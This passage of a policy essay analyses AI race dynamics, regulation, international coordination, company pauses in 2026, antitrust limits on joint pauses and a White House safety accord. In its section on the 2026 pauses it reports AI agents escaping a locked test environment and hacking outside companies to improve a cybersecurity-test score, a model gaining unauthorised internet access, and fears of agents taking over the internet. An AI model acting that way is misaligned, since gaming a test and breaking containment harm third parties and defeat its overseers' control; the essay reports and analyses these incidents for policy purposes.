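Anthropic replies that the laws it has backed exempt smaller firms. Amodei's essay says Anthropic helped to pass California's 2025 law, which imposes many of its duties only on firms with revenue above $500 million. Miller's ten-person start-up is a weak example, because it is very unlikely to reach that figure and unlikely to train a model large enough for the compulsory tests Amodei now proposes.

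His argument is stronger for a mid-sized company. Suppose the tests cost any company $30 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion, but 5 percent for a challenger that earns $600 million. Amodei's essay sets its threshold by computing power alone, so the rule would also cover a newcomer that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing. Exempting that newcomer would answer the charge of capture, but its model could be as dangerous as anyone else's. Funding the tests with public money, or with a levy in proportion to revenue, would address the cost without exempting anyone.

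The same rules could burden open-weight developers more than others. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can pass a test by adding filters, but one that publishes the parameters cannot rely on filters. Amodei's essay does not single out open-weight models, but a power to block unsafe releases would probably affect them most. Part of that burden reflects a real difference in risk, so the heavier burden does not prove capture.

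### What would tell the motives apart

A company may also want a rule for the more innocent reason that it expects to be better off when the rule binds everyone, like the firms in the two-firm table or the employers who supported workers' compensation. Companies that want to keep out newcomers and companies that want relief from a race will both call for regulation, so the call alone is little evidence of a company's motive. The two motives lead to different predictions about the details.

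| | A company seeking protection | A company seeking relief from the race |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule should bind | Small rivals and newcomers too | Itself and its closest rivals |
| Duties it supports | Those it already meets | Also some that would cost it a good deal |
| Enforcement | Auditors it can choose, and low fines | Independent auditors, and fines that would hurt |
| Results after some years | Fewer newcomers, higher prices, little extra testing | More testing by every large developer, fewer serious incidents |

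Anthropic's support for laws that spare small companies fits the right-hand column. So does Amodei's call for a government power to block model releases, including Anthropic's, although he would limit it to four kinds of risk. Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. They would have more reason to welcome a plan that kept out a fourth competitor than one aimed at their own companies.

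Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require, which is harder to interpret. It could be trying to raise rivals' costs, but a company that loses time by testing more than its rivals would ask for the same law. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic supports duties it does not yet meet, and which amendments its lobbyists request when a bill is close to passing. A company can also have both motives, and the results in the last row will take years to appear.

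One quick way to test whether a company wants relief from the race is to ask if it would let someone else choose and pay its outside testers. It should be glad to, because a rule that its rivals can evade by hiring a friendly auditor gives it no relief. Amodei's essay leaves open who would choose and pay the testers.

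## Rules that stop at a border

However well a government audits the laboratories in its territory, it has no power over those abroad. The firms it regulates can also threaten to leave. Governments can therefore face the same incentives as the firms in the two-firm table, with each attracting business by demanding less safety than its neighbours.

### Competition between governments

Every merchant ship is subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies, and the owner can choose the country. In 1922 two American liners moved to Panama's register so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition, and many owners followed to get cheaper crews and looser rules. Liberia later opened its own register. A country that tightened its rules alone would mostly have lost ships and their fees to other countries. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the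 world's shipping capacity.

Competition can also pull standards up. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and its market was too big for carmakers to abandon. German manufacturers already built cars that met the American limits, so they supported stricter European limits, which would cost them less than they would cost their French and Italian rivals. But the effect applies mainly to products rather than how they are made. Selling cars in California requires a carmaker to clean up their exhaust, but not the waste water from its factory in Germany.

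The European Union's AI Act could have a similar effect, because a developer that trains one model for the whole world has to do some of its safety work for everybody. But filters can differ from country to country, and a model that a company uses only internally may never enter the European market.

The law professor Richard Revesz argued in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992) that competition between American states need not lower standards. If a factory would bring a state wages and taxes worth 10 and do harm worth 6 to the people who breathe its smoke, the state gains 4 by accepting it. A neighbouring state whose residents would put the harm at 12 turns it away. Both decisions are sensible, and competition has sent the factory to the state whose residents mind it less. Revesz added that federal minimum standards for pollution might only shift the competition, since states could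 cut taxes or worker protection instead.

This argument holds only if the harm stays where the factory is, and Revesz accepted that it does not cover smoke that crosses a state line. If the harm is 12 but 9 of it blows into the next state, the first state counts only 3 and accepts a factory that does society more harm than good. The argument also depends on governments weighing their residents' interests fairly, which Stigler would have doubted. It applies quite well to the noise and water use of a data centre, but not to an AI system that escapes and attacks computers abroad.

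### Inspecting ships in port

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. France could not change Liberia's laws, but ships must call at ports to earn money, and in port they are subject to the local authorities. In 1982 fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, in which each promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports.

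An inspector checks a ship's certificates and general condition, looks more closely if something seems wrong, and can detain the ship until the owner repairs serious faults. Ships from countries that never ratified the safety treaties get no easier treatment. The delay also penalizes the owner, because a ship stuck in port earns nothing.

The members share their results, and since 2011 they have inspected risky ships about every six months and the safest ones only every two or three years. A ship's rating depends partly on how other ships with the same flag have done in inspections. Shipowners who use a lax register therefore lose more time to inspections, which gives registers a reason to become stricter. Members can also ban a ship after repeated detentions.

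Inspectors detained ships in about 9.5 percent of inspections in 2000 and in under 5 percent in 2005. Ships could have become safer, or the worst ones could have gone to other regions. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008), looked at about 4,000 Swedish inspections and found 63 percent fewer faults at a ship's next inspection. Inspections probably didn't cause all of that drop, since unusually bad results tend to improve anyway, as with workplace injuries. A drop in faults is also not the same as a drop in accidents. Still, the evidence suggests that inspections get faults repaired.

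For AI, the equivalent would be to test every model sold in a country, wherever its developer is based. This works only on developers that want customers there. Port inspections have a similar limit, since inspectors seldom see the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil past European coasts without stopping.

### A treaty that outsiders wanted to join

CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the whole planet from ultraviolet light. Each country could hope the others would give them up, and a factory that closed in one country could reopen in another. Economists call this second problem leakage, meaning that a regulated activity moves to places or actors the rule does not reach.

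The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut their use of CFCs and stop trading them with countries outside the treaty. The ban later covered products containing CFCs. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argued that these trade restrictions changed countries' incentives to join. Suppose that staying outside saves a country 3 but costs it 1 in lost trade for every country that has joined. With two members, an outsider saves 3 and loses 2, so it stays out. With four members it loses 4, so it joins, which raises the cost of staying out for the rest. As in a stag hunt, there are two equilibria, one where every country stays out and one where every country joins, and the difficulty is getting enough countries to join to pass the tipping point. The treaty addressed this by taking effect only after at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's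 consumption had ratified it.

Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. The world has phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls. According to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The trade restrictions were only part of the reason the ozone treaty worked. From 1990, a fund also paid poorer countries' extra costs. Ozone was an unusually easy case too. An official estimate that Barrett cites put America's benefits from acting alone at about 65 times the cost, and few people would claim a similar return from slowing down AI.

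Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to a trade that members of a safety agreement could restrict. A handful of countries control the supply and could sell only to countries that adopt a safety floor. But a restriction gives an outsider a reason to join only if joining would lift it. In his November essay, Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Under that policy, China would not get the chips by agreeing to the safety rules, so the controls may slow China down but, unlike Montreal's trade restrictions, give it no reason to join.

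### The argument about China

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often say that it would give China the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to win was to out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters said was necessary to win the race, but it never became law. Companies have argued this too. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause would give power to adversaries.

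Chinese leaders talk about the race in much the same way, and according to Abiri their rules reflect this. A 2023 draft on generative AI would have required a licence for every service. The final version dropped that requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls. So China does regulate AI, but it has relaxed its rules with competition in mind.

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and argues that this belief rests on three assumptions. The first is that a lead lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation substantially. Abiri responds mainly with evidence from environmental law, citing a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The third is that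 racing makes a country more secure. Abiri thinks racing leaves every country exposed, first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons made with AI's help, and eventually to systems that nobody can control.

The last reply seems the best of the three. If an American system causes a catastrophe because nobody tested it properly, its lead over the Chinese one does not protect Americans. The reply about short leads is weaker. If rivals catch up in months, deregulation brings little lasting advantage, but a slowdown of a few months could also lose the lead altogether. Whether that matters depends on how much a country could do with a brief lead. Abiri's evidence on innovation is also only distantly related to AI, and a rule that limited the speed of research would slow research by design.

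Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China stays close behind America in models while it develops its chips, and hopes to lead in applications such as manufacturing. If that is right, a rule that keeps AI out of American factories could help China more than a rule on how companies test their largest models.

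### How much time a lead can buy

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

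The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The site appears to have computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

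China is limited more by chips than by data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. But *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. American policy could shrink that gap quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

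Chinese models are surprisingly only seven months behind, despite such a large gap in computing power. This is partly because Chinese developers use their chips efficiently, and partly because they learn from American models, for example by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down, since a rival that depends on copying would slow down too.

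A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Measure the lead, G, in months of progress at the leader's normal speed. If the leader slows to a fraction s of that speed and the rival continues at a fraction f, the lead lasts G / (f − s) months. Compared with going at full speed, the leader gains

G × (1 − s) / (f − s)

months for safety work before the rival draws level. The table uses a lead of seven months.

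| Rival's speed once the leader slows | Time gained if the leader stops | Time gained if the leader goes at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 7 months |
| 80% | about 9 months | about 12 months |
| 60% | about 12 months | 35 months |

If a rival doesn't depend on copying the leader, the leader can delay by at most its seven-month lead without falling behind, however it spreads the delay. If the rival partly depends on copying, a gentle slowdown gives the leader more time than a full stop, at least if the rival moves at the same speed in both cases. The rival might move more slowly after a full stop, because it would have nothing new to copy.

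In his September essay, Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. On these figures, the United States could not gain that much time by acting alone if China can maintain full speed by itself, but it might if China can't. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of f. The table also assumes that the United States uses up its entire lead, which no government would plan to do, and a seven-month lead may matter more than it used to now that AI speeds up AI research.

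Ordinary safety rules cause far less delay than a long pause. If a law requires four weeks of tests before each release, and developers keep training the next model in the meantime, the country's lead shrinks by four weeks in total, not four weeks per model. The argument that China would catch up is therefore a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a fairly weak objection to compulsory testing.

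### Models that anyone can download

Port inspection works because ships have to come into port, but open-weight models pass through no such checkpoint. Anyone can download one from a foreign website and remove its safeguards. A country can regulate the companies that host such a model for others, but this will not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

Several of the best open-weight models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, are Chinese. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, puts them four months behind the American frontier. If so, a dangerous ability that American law requires developers to keep behind filters could be freely available about four months later, unless the Chinese developer or its government held it back. A national rule may therefore delay misuse by only a few months, during which people could patch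 software or prepare vaccines.

A national rule does more to address dangers that come from the frontier itself. The risk that a laboratory will lose control of its most capable system depends on how that laboratory behaves, and an older model on somebody's laptop is less of a threat. Rules on the leader may also affect the followers. *America First*, a commentary on the pacing proposals, argues that Kimi K3 borrows from American models, so slowing American development would probably slow open models elsewhere. It acknowledges that copying does not explain all of Kimi K3's abilities and that the model's developers are very talented.

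### Trading technology for restraint

Countries have no government above them to fine those that cheat, so each side must find an agreement worth keeping. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for such an agreement in a model of two countries racing towards a transformative AI system. Research produces smaller discoveries along the way. These benefit the country that makes them, but some turn out to harm both countries. The leading country can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stops pursuing the dangerous technology.

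Suppose research costs the laggard 3 per period and gives it a 20 percent chance of a prize worth 20. Racing is then worth 4 − 3 = 1 to the laggard, so technology worth 2 is enough to persuade it to stop. When it stops, the leader's chance of the prize rises from 80 to 100 percent, which is worth 4, and the leader no longer has to worry about accidents in the laggard's laboratories.

Cash would not work as well as shared technology. If the leader paid the laggard in installments, the leader would still pull further ahead each year. Once the laggard's chance of winning had fallen to 5 percent, racing would bring it an expected gain of 1 at a cost of 3, so it could no longer threaten to race and the leader could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal at the start. A lump sum would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared technology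 keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

Whether such a deal is possible depends on how far one country is ahead of the other. If the smaller discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will agree not to compete. But if they are valuable and the final prize is large, the laggard has reason to continue its research, and the leader will make a deal only if the laggard is close enough to threaten its lead. In some conditions, a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

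Current AI looks more like the case in which smaller discoveries are valuable, since companies already earn a lot from each new model. If so, the export controls that protect the American lead also have a drawback, because if China fell very far behind, it would have less to bargain with and could carry on alone with whatever safety standards it liked.

Stafford and Trager give the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of such a bargain. Under the treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build the weapons, but only nine have. Alliances are part of the reason, and critics say the civilian help has spread weapons technology. This problem is worse for AI, because it is hard to find an AI discovery that would help hospitals without also helping rival laboratories.

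Information is safer to share than technology, but some kinds are safer than others. Models of AI races give conflicting results on whether rivals behave more safely when they can see each other's capabilities. Accident reports avoid much of this problem, because a rival can learn about a danger from them without learning exactly how far ahead anyone is. Safety methods are probably worth sharing too, although a rival that is behind might use the extra safety margin to go faster, as the racing drivers did.

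The US and Chinese governments have started with measures to share information, which do not commit either side to develop AI more slowly. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also hoped to exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

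### What an agreement would have to check

A treaty that did limit AI development would need some way to catch cheating. Stafford and Trager find that such an agreement can work even with imperfect monitoring. As with fines, a modest chance of detection can be enough if the side that cheats has a lot to lose, so the more both sides gain from the agreement, the less they need to rely on accurate monitoring.

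Countries can detect violations of the Montreal Protocol from abroad because CFCs mix into the air, where anyone can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and a year later measurements from stations in Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Air monitoring stations can't detect an AI training run in another country.

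The Horinger study suggests that outsiders can, unaided, locate a large data centre, see whether its fans are turning, and estimate its computing power to within a factor of two or so. They cannot see whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To check that, an agreement would need inspectors inside the building or chip records that both sides trusted. It would also have to cover smaller and smaller sites as training methods improve.

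Inspectors could verify a treaty that only limited computing power by counting chips. For a treaty on safety, they would also have to establish whether a laboratory had run its tests, what it had found, and what it was doing with models it had not released. That means giving a rival power's inspectors, or neutral ones, something like the access that Amodei has promised outside evaluators at Anthropic. Neither government is likely to allow this soon, partly because inspectors who can check a laboratory's safety work can also learn its secrets.

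## How far frontier AI companies can restrain themselves

The leading AI companies could slow down now without a treaty or a law. Seven in ten hockey players already wore helmets before the league required them, and a race among half a dozen companies might also end largely through voluntary choices. Several of these companies tried to restrain themselves in 2026, which gives some evidence of how far voluntary restraint can go.

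### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies may all prefer to be careful and still fail to be, because each fears losing ground to the others. They named five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to part of the two-firm table, in which each firm got 3 if both were careful and 2 if both were hasty, while a firm that was hasty alone got 4 and its careful rival got 1.

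| Condition | Meaning | In the two-firm table |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Developers expect one another to be careful | Each firm thinks its rival will probably be careful |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all are careful | The 3 is high |
| Low exposure | A developer that is careful alone loses little | The 1 is not far below the 2 |
| Low advantage | A developer that is careless alone gains little | The 4 is not far above the 3 |
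| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if all are careless | The 2 is low |

With the original numbers, trust isn't enough to make a firm careful, because even a firm that is certain its rival will be careful does better by being hasty. Trust can help only if the payoff for being hasty alone falls. If it falls from 4 to 2.5, being careful becomes the better choice for any firm that thinks the chance of its rival being careful is above two-thirds. A further change of 0.5 in favor of care, in any one of the four payoffs, lowers the required chance to one-half.

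Repeated competition can also make care worthwhile. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, with no finishing line. In such a race, a firm that cheats gains 1 once, but if its rival responds by being hasty from then on, the firm loses 1 in every later round. With the numbers in the table, the firm does better by staying careful if it expects more than one further round. But this requires the rival to notice the cheating, and a company that expects AI to design its own successors soon may think the present round is the last one that matters.

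### Competing to be safer

Anthropic's founders hoped to go beyond mutual restraint and start what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a safe practice is possible and its rivals copy it. His main example is hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

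This is plausible, although the evidence comes from the head of the company whose strategy it supports. Amodei also admits that the strategy has a drawback, because it works best for the leading company, and a leading company speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He also worries that some recruits praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

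Safety frameworks allow a rough test of how fast companies copy one another. These documents set out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what safeguards it will require if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed after 3 months, Google DeepMind after 8 and Meta after 17. Rivals copied the idea without a law requiring it, but 17 months is a long time in this industry, and a company can publish a framework without making it strict.

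The frameworks also take careless competitors into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

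Such clauses limit a company's exposure, one of the five conditions, and might even deter a rival that would prefer everybody to be careful. But they mean a single careless company could loosen all the others' promises. That company could be outside the United States, since several of the best open-weight models come from China.

### The pauses of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. On 4 June it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but none took up the offer. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks,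 had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

An accident had more effect than these appeals. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI down. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone.

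On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and covered only some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers as a result. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of the model had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200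 plan.

Siddiqui also reports that Altman had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting. The next day, Amodei published his call to slow down. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models are capable enough to do so.

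Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was employee-level access for outside evaluators, the only step Anthropic could take alone. The second was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the call, while Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious and the White House pushed back. Altman said that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

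OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI may have gone about a month longer than planned without a new flagship model. OpenAI has since said that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

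*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes evidence of the opposite tendency from the same week. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. The report came out while Altman was on stage presenting new products. He also said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

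No rival seems to have matched either of OpenAI's pauses. Outside evaluation spread faster, and within seventeen days of Amodei's essay, five other companies had promised to let independent auditors or evaluators assess their safety controls. This is one of the better examples of a race to the top, but it took a White House meeting to secure the promise, which was weaker than Anthropic's because it didn't require companies to give auditors the same access as employees.

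### Six weeks that postpone danger by three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Reuters, cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), although one morning's share price is weak evidence of what a delay costs.

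In modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The company is postponing one training run while its research continues, so the later run will presumably benefit from what it discovers in the meantime.

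The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the group expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. It expects the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends for a law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts by people who want a far longer slowdown.

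On the same day, OpenAI proposed requiring all developers to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models reached an agreed threshold. It did not respond with a delay of its own. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and said that its own pause had hurt it competitively. It did not specify the first threshold or what would count as passing the check.

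The companies could restrain themselves in 2026 without losing their place at the frontier because most of the steps they took were short or let most of their research continue. For the same reason, those steps probably gained little time. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz thinks it has done so only sometimes. But a pause of several months could make any of these companies fall behind the frontier, and no company has taken one alone.

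### Why a joint pause may be illegal

A company that slows down by itself breaks no antitrust law, but companies that agree to slow down together might. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reason for them, including most agreements to limit output. A joint pause might count as one of these, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

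In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) shows how the legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. He considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would stop work on it and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models. They would all resume once they met agreed safety thresholds.

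If each company decides for itself whether to pause, it runs little antitrust risk, because there is no agreement. If the companies sign a formal agreement, a court might rule it illegal without considering the safety benefits. They would have a better defence if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would hold back another company's products. A pause works best if companies commit to it, verify it and punish anyone who breaks it, but doing so also makes it easier to prove that they have an agreement.

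A court that did weigh benefits and harms might still reject safety as a justification. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and in 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, since most of the victims would be outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to warn it about years of litigation, damages of three times the harm and lawsuits by individual states.

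Chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. If Felstead is right about the law, the subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same idea is not obviously one. The case could still make executives more reluctant to discuss safety with one another.

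According to the same report, Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao oppose an exemption and called the industry's request a ruse. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption, and most of those who answered also opposed a formal one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead opposes a general exemption because the industry is already concentrated and companies could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. For example, if the largest developers agreed to postpone their next models, they could keep selling the current ones without cutting prices, and it would be hard for an outsider to tell whether they had agreed to the delay for safety or for profit.

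An antitrust exemption also would not make a reluctant company join an agreement, although it might let those that did join write a contract that courts would enforce. Felstead would prefer a statute that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability, but he thinks this is unlikely in the near term. Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Even companies that want to restrain themselves may therefore need a law to do it together.

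### The White House accord

The companies' most formal joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not, nor did any Chinese developer.

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection. First, internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking other systems. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company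 fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and he still opposes federal legislation, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

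The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
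| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors, who will check whether the company is keeping its promises |

Hiring an auditor is easier than passing an audit, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the companies have also not fully defined the "key areas" that their controls must monitor. Each company will write its own minimum standards, so a company could meet every deadline with weak standards.

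### Does it still pay to cheat?

In the two-firm table, care became the better choice once the chance of detection multiplied by the fine exceeded 1. The accord has no fine, so the only penalties are informal. Staff may resign from a company that breaks the accord, customers may leave, and Anthropic, which now has public shareholders, could face lawsuits if it misled them about its controls. The resignations and public alarm of September probably influenced the companies, but these penalties depend on outsiders finding out what a company has done.

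The accord does little to help them. Auditors report to the company's board, and none of the promises requires the company to publish the findings or show them to its rivals. A careful company therefore cannot tell whether the others are careful too. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. If the signatories published their auditors' findings, they would have some basis for trusting one another, which is the first of the five conditions.

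The accord also does not limit speed, so a company can set up all four layers of protection and still train its next model as fast as its computers allow. Better controls should make each model somewhat safer, and they might have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the reward for being first is as large as before, so a company under pressure still has a reason to shorten an investigation or overrule its safety team.

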